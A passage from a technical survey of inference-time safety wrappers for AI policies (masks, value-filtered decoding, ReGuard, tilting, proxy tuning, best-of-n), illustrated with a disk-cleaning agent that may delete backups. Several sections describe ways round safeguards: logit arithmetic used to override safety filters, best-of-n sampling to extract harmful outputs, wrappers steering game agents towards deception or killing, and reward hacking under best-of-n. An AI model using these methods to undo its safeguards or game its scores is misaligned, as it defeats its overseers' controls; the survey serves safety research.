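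The proof does not cover reasoning written inside the required format, where the mask can change the reasoning. The 1.6-point loss that Lee and colleagues measured is therefore consistent with the proof. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes how such a loss might occur in models with fewer than three billion parameters. These models may need to write out intermediate steps, and a rigid format forces those steps into fields designed for software. The model can then give a wrong answer in a valid format, which a format check won't detect.

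In tests on eleven open models, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues found that masks helped most when they contained information about the answer. For example, one task asks for the last letters of four names, joined together, so a mask can require exactly four letters. Constraints like this, which encode a fact about the task as well as a format, raised scores by up to 17.4%. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" also usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of competition problems by 6.6%.

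Both groups recommend letting the model reason freely and imposing the format afterwards. An earlier paper from the French group, *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), does this in a single pass by switching the mask on when the model tries to end its answer. Every output had a valid format, and the method used 5 to 20 extra tokens. Forcing a format can lower quality, mostly by making the model reason in that format. Masking only the final answer is usually safe.

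### When the remaining actions are poor

A mask's result is undefined if it removes every remaining action. Suppose top-p at 0.75 runs first and leaves the disk agent with only compressing and deleting old logs, and a legal order then forbids touching the logs. The rescaling step would divide by zero. If the mask runs first and also protects the backups, the only action left is asking the owner, and its probability rises from 0.10 to 1. The KL divergence is then 2.30, a sign that the wrapper is making the decision almost alone.

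A correct shield avoids this problem by planning ahead, but most wrappers need a fallback. Some projection methods continue with the plan from the previous step. The filter by Einbinder and colleagues draws a fixed number of candidate tokens. If all of them fail its safety threshold, it uses the highest-scoring one, which lets the text continue but breaks the rule.

A mask can also move probability to an action almost as bad as the one it blocks. In a different situation, the disk agent might have a 0.60 probability of deleting the backups, 0.39 of overwriting them with empty files and 0.01 of asking. A mask that blocks only the delete command raises the probability of overwriting to 0.975, so the chance of losing the backups falls only from 0.99 to 0.975. In general, if the harmful actions have total probability $h$ and the mask removes $r$ of it, the remaining chance of harm is $(h-r)/(1-r)$.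 Blocking one harmful action therefore reduces the risk only slightly when nearly all the remaining probability is on other harmful actions.

Projection would do even worse here. Overwriting is the permitted action nearest to deleting, so the chance of losing the backups would stay at 0.99. Replacing the blocked action with a question to the owner would cut that chance to 0.39. Masking keeps the model's relative preferences among the remaining actions, which is useful only if those preferences are good.

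### Two safety filters for language models

No formal grammar defines harmful text, so a filter for it needs a learned estimate of harm. Einbinder and colleagues' value-filtered decoding estimates the probability $V$ that the whole response will be safe if the base model continues from a given token. The filter masks every token whose $V$ is below a threshold $c$.

Any such filter sometimes interrupts a response that would have ended safely anyway. Einbinder and colleagues bound how often this happens. If the base model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, the share of its safe responses that the filter would interrupt is at most

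$$\frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

and the bound for a set of prompts averages the second factor over them. With $p = 0.90$, a threshold of 0.5 interrupts at most 11.1% of safe responses, and a threshold of 0.2 at most 2.8%. The proof uses the fact that $V$ behaves like a fair game under the base policy: its expected value after the next token equals its present value. A response that ends safely can therefore only rarely pass through a point where safety looked very unlikely.

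The formula requires the true $V$, which is unknown, so in practice a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal state. A separate set of safe responses is used to choose a threshold that keeps the interruption rate below a target. This restores a guarantee if new prompts resemble the ones in that set, but the guarantee covers only needless interruptions, not how many harmful responses get through.

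On three sets of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. A method based on tilting reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. But the filter's targets allowed it to interrupt up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe responses, which are loose limits. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, both labelled the training data and judged the results.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for InferenceGuard in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. They assume a model that gives each part of a response a harm score of zero or more, and a budget that the total must not exceed. They make each choice depend on the remaining budget as well, and set an infinite penalty for exhausting it. Any policy with a chance of exhausting the budget therefore has an infinite expected cost, so if an optimal policy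 with finite expected cost exists, it stays within budget with probability 1.

"Safe" here means within the cost model's budget. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a low score, that answer still counts as safe under the theorem. The theorem also applies to the optimal policy, which the working system only approximates by searching over sampled continuations, using a large finite penalty and a learned predictor of future costs.

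In tests, the system stayed within budget on 100% of prompts with Beaver-7B-v3, which has safety training. With Alpaca-7B, which does not, it stayed within budget on 91.04%, so about one response in eleven broke a limit that the optimal policy would almost never break. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues leave the study of deliberate attempts to defeat the model's safeguards to later work.

### Correcting an action instead of refusing it

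Many filters respond to danger by refusing to act, which works when doing nothing is harmless. A driving agent that refuses to steer as its car approaches an obstacle will crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces ReGuard, a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a better one.

ReGuard's design is based on control theory. For each situation, it estimates the closest the agent would come to failure if it did its best to stay safe from then on. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. The guardrail allows the agent's action if the estimate after that action is positive, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest estimate. The logic resembles that of a shield's winning region, but a small language model learns the estimates from simulated outcomes, so they are not proven correct.

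In a simulated driving task described to the models in text, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it did all the steering. A version with direct access to the car's position did so in 85.2%, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, did so in 39.5%.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to protect three Llama driving agents, and compared it with a retrained version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier that could only stop the run. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate because its stops ended the simulation before a crash, but it did not raise the share of runs that reached the goal. ReGuard raised that share for all three agents. Adding a good recovery policy to LlamaGuard hardly helped, because the classifier had learned to recognise actions that cause a crash at the next step, when it was often too late to steer away.

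The other tests give weaker support. In a shopping task, the guardrail had to bring a cart below $50 before checkout. It succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, against five for an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, but eight carts is a small sample, and GPT-4o did equally well without special training. In a third task, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. The experimenters supplied the correct steering direction, so this tested whether the guardrail could persuade the driver, not whether it could find the right direction itself. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%.

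ReGuard's main weakness is that it overestimates its ability to recover. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions that led to situations where its own recovery policy then failed. Training also requires a simulator that reliably reports harm and a fixed definition of failure. A collision or an exceeded budget is easy to define this way, but many of the harms that an agent on a company's servers could cause are not.

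## Reweighting actions by an outside score

An outside score can express degrees of preference between actions. For example, it can make the disk agent prefer compressing old logs to deleting them, which a mask can't do because it only allows or forbids actions. The score may come from a reward model, a classifier or a second policy, and the wrapper has to balance it against what the base policy learned in training.

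### Tilting as a trade between score and change

Suppose a classifier that estimates the risk of losing data gives a score of 1 to asking the owner, 1 to compressing old logs, 0 to deleting old logs and −2 to deleting the backups. A wrapper that used only these scores would treat asking and compressing as equals and lose the base policy's strong preference for compressing. A compromise is to look for the policy $q$ that maximises

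$$\mathbb{E}_q[s(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term is the expected score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy $\pi$, and $\beta$ sets its price. The solution is the tilted policy:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,e^{s(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi(b)\,e^{s(b)/\beta}$$

The proof takes the logarithm of this formula and solves it for the score, which gives $s(a) = \beta\,[\log \pi^*(a) - \log \pi(a) + \log Z]$. With this in place of $s(a)$, the $\log \pi$ terms in the objective cancel, and what remains is

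$$\mathbb{E}_q[s(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero only when $q$ is the tilted policy.

The strength of the tilt is $1/\beta$. At strength 1, the wrapper multiplies the disk agent's base probabilities by 2.718, 2.718, 1 and 0.135, then divides each product by their sum, 1.944.

| Strength | Ask the owner | Compress old logs | Delete old logs | Delete backups | Expected score | KL divergence |
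|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.124 | 0.622 | 0.226 | 0.028 | 0.69 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.140 | 0.699 | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.82 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.780 | 0.063 | 0.0004 | 0.94 | 0.316 |
| Limit of high strength | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.511 |

At strength 1, the chance of deleting the backups at least once in ten runs falls from 65% to about 7%. Asking and compressing have the same score, so compressing stays five times as likely as asking at every strength.

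With $\beta = 1$, the tilted policy's expected score minus its KL divergence is 0.665. The mask that forbids deleting backups gets 0.561, and always compressing gets 0.307. A mask is an extreme case of tilting, in which forbidden actions score minus infinity and all others score the same. With finite scores, tilting makes bad actions rare but not impossible. A flawed score does more damage as the strength of the tilt increases.

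### Training towards the same policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, maximises the same objective by changing the model's weights. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the ideal result of this training is the tilted policy. They interpret the base policy as a prior belief, the exponentiated score as evidence, and the tilted policy as the updated belief.

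The penalty keeps the model's responses varied. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the score captures human preferences perfectly.

On this view, choosing a target policy and reaching it are separate problems. Training tries to reach the target by adjusting the model's weights, while a wrapper tries to reach it by changing how the system samples. Either can fail because the method doesn't get close to its target, or because the score leaves out something people want, which switching from training to a wrapper doesn't fix.

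The equivalence holds only for ideal training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that results of this kind are only suggestive of what happens in practice, where developers may also limit the change by stopping training early. Wrappers also fall short of the ideal. Computing $Z$ for four actions takes one short sum, but a language model has too many possible responses to list, and scoring an unfinished response is also difficult.

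### Multiplying policies and averaging them

The outside score can come from a second policy $\rho$, and there are two common ways to combine it with the base policy. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 on the second policy, they are

$$\text{product: } \frac{\pi(a)^{1-w}\rho(a)^{w}}{\sum_b \pi(b)^{1-w}\rho(b)^{w}} \qquad\qquad \text{average: } (1-w)\,\pi(a) + w\,\rho(a)$$

The product is closely related to tilting. If the score is $\log \rho(a)$, tilting multiplies $\pi(a)$ by a power of $\rho(a)$, and the product is the tilted policy at a higher temperature.

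Suppose the company starts with the masked disk agent, which never deletes backups, and combines it with a policy that someone trained to free as much space as possible. With equal weights, the two rules give very different results:

| Policy | Ask the owner | Compress old logs | Delete old logs | Delete backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked disk agent | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Space-freeing policy | 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
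| Average | 0.056 | 0.378 | 0.367 | 0.200 |
| Product | 0 | 0.477 | 0.523 | 0 |

Under the average, deleting the backups becomes possible again, with a probability of 0.2. The product still rules it out, but also rules out asking the owner, because the space-freeing policy never does that. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as a veto, which each member policy has under the product but not under the average.

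*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) explains that, with equal weights, the two rules also minimise different quantities. The average minimises the mean KL divergence from the original policies to the combined one. This divergence is infinite if the combined policy leaves out an action that either original policy uses, so the average has to keep all such actions. The product minimises the mean KL divergence in the other direction, which is infinite if the combined policy uses an action to which either original policy gives zero probability.

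In practice, a low base probability usually makes an action unlikely without ruling it out, because a softmax never outputs an exact zero. At strength 1, an action with a base probability of one in a million can still compete if its score is about 14 higher than its rivals', since $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million.

Averaging policies is a weak safety measure because sampling from the average is the same as tossing a weighted coin at each step to decide which policy acts. If a cautious policy that never deletes backups has half the weight and the original disk agent has the other half, the averaged policy still deletes them with probability 0.05.

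### Borrowing the effect of training from a smaller model

A product can also include a policy with a negative exponent, which means dividing by it. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use this to give a large model the effects of training that only a small model received. If $\pi^-$ is the small model before its extra training and $\pi^+$ is the same model afterwards, the wrapped policy is

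$$\pi_w(a) \propto \pi(a)\,\frac{\pi^+(a)}{\pi^-(a)}$$

Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the small model's trained to untrained probabilities, then renormalizing, adjusts the large model only for what training changed in the small one. This is tilting at strength 1, with the logarithm of the ratio as the outside score. It is also the DExperts calculation, with the untrained small model as the anti-expert. If training changed a small model's probabilities for the disk task from 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20 to 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, the ratios would be 2, 1, 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying the disk agent's probabilities by these ratios and renormalizing gives 0.211, 0.526, 0.237 and 0.026.

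Liu and colleagues applied proxy tuning to Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta that includes untuned and chat versions. They used the untuned and chat 7-billion-parameter models to steer the untuned 70-billion-parameter model. Its score on grade-school maths problems rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model. The share of toxic continuations on a test of hateful prompts fell from 67.4% to zero. Across five measures, proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and chat versions at 70 billion parameters, and 91% at 13 billion.

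Those percentages make the method look better than it is, because the 7-billion-parameter chat model alone would close roughly three quarters of the gap at 70 billion by the same measure. The large model's contribution is the difference between the method's result and the small chat model's. It is clearest in maths, where the small chat model scored only 23.0%.

The formula can also start from the small tuned model and use the difference between the large and small untuned models as the correction, which is meant to isolate what greater size adds. That correction added little on programming tests. The small code model solved 53.6% of one set of problems, while the proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model solved 50.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that general pretraining at a larger scale doesn't help a model that has already specialised.

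The method can make very unlikely tokens likely. The small maths expert had learned to put four hash signs before its final answer, and over 99.7% of the steered models' answers did the same.

In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer long reasoning, which is less local than a format. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason at length, check its work and backtrack. It raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on six maths, science and coding tests from 35.0 to 42.5, though the small model's own average was below both scores. Full fine-tuning of the large model on 800,000 examples reached 60.2, so the wrapper closed about 30% of the gap.

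The basic formula requires all the models to share a vocabulary, because it combines their logits token by token. Zhang and colleagues avoided this requirement by matching similar tokens across vocabularies. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte, and uses a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to steer Llama 3.1 8B. The steered model consistently beat both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model.

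Nothing in the arithmetic restricts it to improvements. Zhang and colleagues list overriding safety filters among its earlier uses.

### Averaging in the MACHIAVELLI games

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested averaging on agents that play text adventures. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, contains 134 such games and labels choices that involve harms such as killing, stealing or deception. The researchers picked ten of the benchmark's 30 test games and trained one agent on each to earn as many points as possible.

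A separate classifier, trained on other games, detects each of ten kinds of violation. Five more cover disutility (making other characters worse off) and four forms of power-seeking. A softmax over a classifier's negated outputs gives a policy that favours the choices least likely to involve that harm. The wrapped policy is a weighted average of this policy and the trained agent's.

In the results below, points are a percentage of the total available, and violations and power-seeking are scaled so that the random agent averages 100.

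| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent, unwrapped | 29.67 | 162.1 | 163.7 |
| Half weight on the classifier | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 |
| Full weight on the classifier | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.65 | 105.7 | 106.3 |
| Random choices | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |

At half weight, violations fall by 62 points, but only to the level of an agent that chooses at random. The wrapped agent also keeps just a fifth of the trained agent's lead in points over random play. An agent trained with the artificial conscience, which penalises actions that a harm classifier flags, keeps almost nine tenths of that lead, with only slightly more violations than the wrapped agent.

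The extended version of *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) gives results for other classifier weights. With a weight of 0.2, violations were 106.0, almost the same as with the artificial conscience, but the agent earned only 19.2 points instead of 27.65.

Much of the fall in violations seems to come from disrupting the agent's play. Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the classifiers to favour harmful choices. At a weight of 0.2, steering towards violations gave a total of 107.8, compared with 106.0 for steering away from them, both far below the unwrapped agent's 162. These games often reward harmful choices, so an agent that plays worse may commit fewer violations whichever way the wrapper steers it.

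The classifiers gave some control over the behaviour they targeted. At a weight of 0.8, the deception score was 70.6 when the wrapper steered away from deception and 158.8 when it steered towards it, compared with 141.8 for the unwrapped agent. The wrapper could also undo training. When it steered the agents with an artificial conscience towards killing, their killing score rose from 102 to 163.

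The table's rows are not strictly comparable. Mujtaba and colleagues steered each agent on one attribute, and each wrapped row averages points and total violations over those agents. The artificial-conscience row describes agents trained to avoid all the harms at once. The paper's separate scores for each violation are even easier to misread. Each comes from the agent steered on that violation, so no single agent achieved all ten reductions. At full weight those ten scores average 68, but the total violations of the agents that produced them average 94.7.

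At full weight, the agent ignores the base policy and follows only the classifier, and it earns about as many points as the random agent. Its result of 94.7 measures the classifier by itself, so it is weak evidence of how well a wrapper can combine the two policies.

Poor classifiers explain part of the weak result. They found about 90% of the harmful choices but also flagged many harmless ones, because harmful choices are rare. Only about 6% of the choices the stealing classifier flagged involved stealing, calculated from its published figures. Perfect labels would not have been enough either, since agents that used the true labels to avoid one harm at a time still averaged 82.3 for total violations and earned only 13.1 points. The unwrapped agent's results also varied greatly between games, and the reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant.

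The experiment tested averages only, so it doesn't show whether a product would have kept more of the agents' skill.

### Multiplying with a frozen controller

Hossain and colleagues tested products, in their study of robot controllers that an organisation can't retrain. They multiplied each fixed controller by a "goal policy", a second policy trained separately for the revised goal. Both policies are bell curves, so the product is one as well. Its centre is an average of the two original centres that also takes account of how narrow each curve is:

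$$\mu = \frac{(1-w)\,\mu_1/\sigma_1^2 + w\,\mu_2/\sigma_2^2}{(1-w)/\sigma_1^2 + w/\sigma_2^2}$$

Suppose a controller's distribution over compressor speeds is centred at 500 revolutions per minute, with a spread of 10, and the goal policy's is centred at 560, with a spread of 20. Multiplying the two with equal weights gives a distribution centred at 512, which is closer to 500 because the controller's distribution is narrower. Averaging the two centres would give 530. If the goal policy's spread were 100, the product's centre would be only 500.6.

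Earlier work treated this product and the KL-penalised form as separate methods. Hossain and colleagues show that the two distributions have the same centre when $\beta = (1-w)/w$ and differ only in spread. Their robots always performed the central action, so the two methods produced the same behaviour. In simulation at equal weights, the returns (total rewards) were identical in all 12 combinations of robot and goal.

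The formula partly protects against a bad goal policy. Hossain and colleagues degraded the goal policy in three ways and compared the product with an additive mix, which averages the two centres. The unwrapped controller's average return was 1,410.5.

| Goal policy | Used alone | Additive mix | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.3 | 164.2 | 1,499.8 |
| Undertrained | 200.4 | 753.3 | 1,110.0 |
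| Trained, then altered with noise | 193.8 | 362.0 | 639.6 |

The product did best in every row, but it matched the unwrapped controller only with the random policy. With the noisy policy, it lost more than half the return. The formula gives less weight to a policy that spreads its probability widely, so it does little to correct one that puts most of its probability on a wrong action.

With an undamaged goal policy, wrapping won in four of the 12 combinations, by 55 to 144 points of return, and lost in three, by 291, 878 and 2,030 points. All three losses came when the revised goal emphasised speed and the controller was already close to its top speed. The comparison also favours wrapping, because it uses whichever method and weight worked best in each combination.

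Further tests suggest that the controller's own competence limits how much wrapping can help. According to the study's table of results, wrapping hurt at least eight of the nine combinations whose controllers were trained partly on expert demonstrations, at every weight tested. One walking robot's return dropped from 4,920 to between 62 and 399 when wrapped, and was 78 with 90% of the weight on its own controller. Hossain and colleagues say the trials ended early, which for such a robot usually means a fall. In nine other combinations, whose controllers were trained on more mixed data, wrapping with 90% of the weight on the controller produced seven ties and two losses.

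Reweighting seems most useful when the controller is competent but has room to improve. A highly skilled controller may depend on precise movements that even a small change disrupts, while one that can't do the task gives the wrapper no useful actions to favor, as the maze test showed. Hossain and colleagues don't yet have a reliable way to tell in advance which controllers are safe to steer.

### Scores that depend on what has already happened

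Some goals, such as fairness, concern the whole course of events. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) shifts an agent's action probabilities towards a fairer division of rewards between several parties. Its welfare measure ranks the parties' total rewards and gives the lowest total the most weight.

A fairness score has to depend on past allocations. If two parties have 10 and 2 units, giving the next unit to the second is fairer, but if the totals are reversed, giving it to the first is fairer, even though the agent's surroundings may look the same in both cases. Siddique and colleagues therefore train a small network that uses the current situation and the totals so far to estimate how much each action will add to welfare. They train it on recordings of the base policy with a little random exploration, so the base policy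 never changes.

In a simulation of two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat, the wrapped agents produced the most equal populations and the highest minimum population. They did better on both measures than agents trained for fairness from the start, and their total rewards were competitive.

The results are less favourable on a harder test, where an agent gathers four crops that regrow at different rates and fairness means a balanced harvest. The figures below are for agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In the inequality column, 0 would mean equal harvests.

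| Agent | Total reward | Inequality | Reward from the worst-off crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwrapped | 700.3 | 0.9997 | 0.01 |
| Tilted towards fairness | 804.1 | 0.8797 | 0.03 |
| Trained for fairness | 483.1 | 0.2783 | 52.12 |

Tilting raised the total reward and slightly reduced inequality, but 90% of the reward still came from one crop and the worst-off crop gained almost nothing. Training for fairness made the harvest far more equal but reduced the total by almost a third. With two other learning algorithms, however, fairness training barely reduced inequality either.

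One likely reason for the small effect is that the base agent rarely visits the neglected crops. The recordings therefore contain little evidence about those crops, and the actions that lead to them start with very low probabilities before tilting. Changing the agent's behavior may take a long run of unusual actions, which modest tilting at each step doesn't reliably produce.

### Setting the strength from a safety budget

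Most of these experiments tried several strengths and compared the results. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate the trade-off from a limit on harm instead. Their method, LARA, uses two outside scores, a reward $r$ for helpfulness and a cost $c$ for harm, and combines them as

$$r_\lambda(a) = r(a) - \lambda\,c(a)$$

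The user sets a budget for the average cost, and LARA finds the value of $\lambda$ at which the tilted policy just meets it. The search is easy because the average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases. LARA samples responses to a small set of prompts, then repeatedly halves the range of $\lambda$.

Suppose the disk agent's reward is the space it frees, scored as 0, 1, 2 and 3 for its four actions, and the only cost is 1 for deleting the backups. Tilting by reward alone at strength 1 would raise the probability of deleting the backups from 0.10 to 0.353. Weighting the cost by $\lambda = 2$ lowers that probability to 0.069, and $\lambda = 4$ lowers it to 0.0099. Meeting a budget of 0.01 therefore requires a $\lambda$ of about 4. At that setting, the agent asks with probability 0.027, compresses with 0.366 and deletes old logs with 0.597.

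Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on two small language models, using best-of-n sampling. Average cost exceeded the budget when $\lambda$ was below the calculated value, and raising $\lambda$ above that value reduced helpfulness more than was needed to meet the budget. They also compared LARA with SafeDPO and Safe-RLHF, which both retrain the model. On 1,024 test prompts, models trained to score helpfulness and harmlessness gave LARA's responses higher scores than SafeDPO's for helpfulness and similar scores for harmlessness. Safe-RLHF had the best combination of the two.

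GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave similar ratings across settings of $\lambda$, including zero. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge does not separate helpfulness from harmlessness well, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but the scoring models come from the same research project as the preference data behind LARA's scores, so their agreement with LARA is weaker evidence than an independent judge's would be.

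LARA's calculation of $\lambda$ applies to complete responses. When a wrapper adjusts each token, the calculated value is only a reasonable guess. In the study, the token-by-token methods made the Llama model less helpful than it was with no wrapper, according to the scoring models. The calibration prompts also need to resemble those the model will receive in use.

A budget for average cost can allow rare disasters. The disk agent that meets its budget of 0.01 has about a 9.5% chance of deleting the backups at least once in ten runs.

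## Choosing among samples, and limits on how far a wrapper can move a policy

Using an outside score to choose among several finished responses works well when the score is accurate, but errors in the score do more damage as the number of samples grows. Limiting the likelihood ratio between the wrapped and base policies keeps the harm to at most a fixed multiple of what the base policy already does.

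### Best-of-n and its soft version

Best-of-n draws $n$ independent samples from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the company scores the disk agent's actions by the space they free: 0 for asking, 1 for compressing old logs, 2 for deleting old logs and 3 for deleting the backups. The wrapped agent then deletes the backups whenever at least one of the $n$ samples is that action. Each sample has a 10% chance of being that action, so the probability is $1 - 0.9^n$. At $n = 10$, the wrapped agent has a 65% chance of deleting the backups in a single run, the same as the unwrapped agent's chance of deleting them at least once in ten runs.

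Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula for actions with no tied scores. Let $F(a)$ be the total base probability of all actions that score no higher than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ the total for those that score lower. All $n$ samples score no higher than $a$ with probability $F(a)^n$, so

$$\pi_n(a) = F(a)^n - F^-(a)^n$$

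The last column below gives a widely used formula for the KL divergence, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

| n | Ask the owner | Compress old logs | Delete old logs | Delete backups | KL divergence | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.350 | 0.450 | 0.190 | 0.157 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.130 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 0.545 | 0.636 |
| 8 | under 0.0001 | 0.017 | 0.414 | 0.570 | 1.067 | 1.204 |
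| 16 | under 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.185 | 0.815 | 1.617 | 1.835 |

Soft best-of-n also draws $n$ samples, but picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to $e^{s(a)/\beta}$. As $n$ grows, its policy approaches the tilted policy. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, cite a bound by Verdun and colleagues on the remaining gap:

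$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{soft}}) \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{V}{n}\right)$$

Here $V$ is the variance of $e^{s(a)/\beta}$ under the base policy, divided by the square of its mean. For the disk agent at strength 1, $V$ is 0.873, so the gap is at most 0.104 with 8 samples and 0.053 with 16. As the number of samples grows, the soft version's probability of deleting the backups therefore approaches the tilted policy's 0.353, whereas under ordinary best-of-n it approaches 1.

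Geuter and colleagues reduce the compute needed for the $n$ samples by drawing them from a smaller model. They then adjust each sample's score by adding a correction for the difference between the two models' probabilities. This method cut response times by up to 28%.

The score used to choose among samples can favour harmful behaviour. If a model gives a harmful response one time in 100, someone who draws 100 responses and keeps the most harmful will get a harmful one 63% of the time. Beirami and colleagues cite published attacks that use best-of-n this way.

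### Why the KL formula is an upper bound

Many papers treated $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. Their proof can use the same line of length 1 that earlier represented a random draw, with the actions' segments in order of score, lowest first. Best-of-n picks $n$ random points on the line and keeps the one furthest to the right. That point lies to the left of $v$ with probability $v^n$, so its density is $nv^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between this density and a uniform one is

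$$\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\ln\left(nv^{n-1}\right)dv = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This integral measures how far the point has moved, but an observer sees only the action, which is the segment that contains the point. An action whose segment runs from $a$ to $b$ has probability $b - a$ under the base policy and $b^n - a^n$ under best-of-n, so it contributes

$$(b^n - a^n)\ln\frac{b^n - a^n}{b - a}$$

to the policy's KL divergence. The part of the integral between $a$ and $b$ is larger than this contribution by $b^n - a^n$ times another KL divergence, the one between the point's distribution within the segment and a uniform distribution there. No KL divergence is negative, so each part of the integral is at least as large as the action's contribution. Adding up the segments gives the bound.

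The bound is close when every segment is short, so that the model rarely draws the same response twice. This is usual for long texts but not for short answers. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula already overestimated the KL divergence by a wide margin at about 20 samples. The disk agent's KL divergence can never exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.303, because best-of-n converges on an action with base probability 0.10, but the formula keeps growing with $n$.

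A related wrapper keeps drawing until a response reaches a fixed score. If a share $w$ of the base policy's responses reach that score, the wrapper needs $1/w$ draws on average and its KL divergence is exactly $\ln(1/w)$, the same as for a mask that allows only those responses. Beirami and colleagues compare this method with best-of-n by how often the chosen response outscores a fresh sample from the base policy. When responses rarely repeat, best-of-10 wins 90.9% of the time with a KL divergence of 1.40. The threshold method wins 87.7% of the time at the same KL divergence, but needs only about four draws on average. The threshold method therefore wins more often for the same amount of computing, though less often for the same amount of change in the policy.

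### When more samples make the result worse

Suppose the score gives deleting the backups 3, but doing so is really worth 0 to the company, the same as asking. The average score rises with $n$, from 1.40 for the base policy to 1.82 at $n = 2$ and 2.81 at $n = 16$. The average true value rises from 1.10 to 1.25 at $n = 2$, then falls to 0.84 at $n = 8$ and 0.37 at $n = 16$. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system's score improves while the true value it was meant to represent gets worse.

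*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports this pattern in three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The models answered mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, and each of four reward models chose among up to 1,024 responses per question. As the number of samples grew, accuracy rose at first and then typically fell, while the reward models' scores continued to rise.

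Whether choosing among samples can work depends partly on coverage, the average likelihood ratio of the ideal policy to the base policy, taken under the ideal policy. A smaller value is better. Hsu and colleagues describe coverage as central to a 2025 analysis by Huang and colleagues. If the ideal disk agent always asks the owner and the base policy does so with probability 0.10, coverage is 1/0.10, or 10. If the base policy gives the ideal response only once in a million draws, coverage is a million, and best-of-n will rarely have that response to choose from.

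The score's error also matters, and it can grow as the policy moves. Let $\varepsilon$ be the score's typical error under the base policy, measured as the root of the mean squared error. The average size of the error under the wrapped policy is then at most

$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}\left[\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right]}$$

The quantity under the root is the average likelihood ratio, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so it gives much less weight to a few very large ratios. Huang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can be too weak to prevent reward hacking, and use a chi-squared penalty instead.

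This changes the reweighting from exponential to linear. With scores between 0 and 1 and a strength of 10, tilting gives a response that scores 1 about 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5. A linear weight of $1 + 10s$ gives it only 1.83 times the weight. In the tests by Hsu and colleagues, linear weighting avoided the late fall in accuracy, but accuracy stopped improving early.

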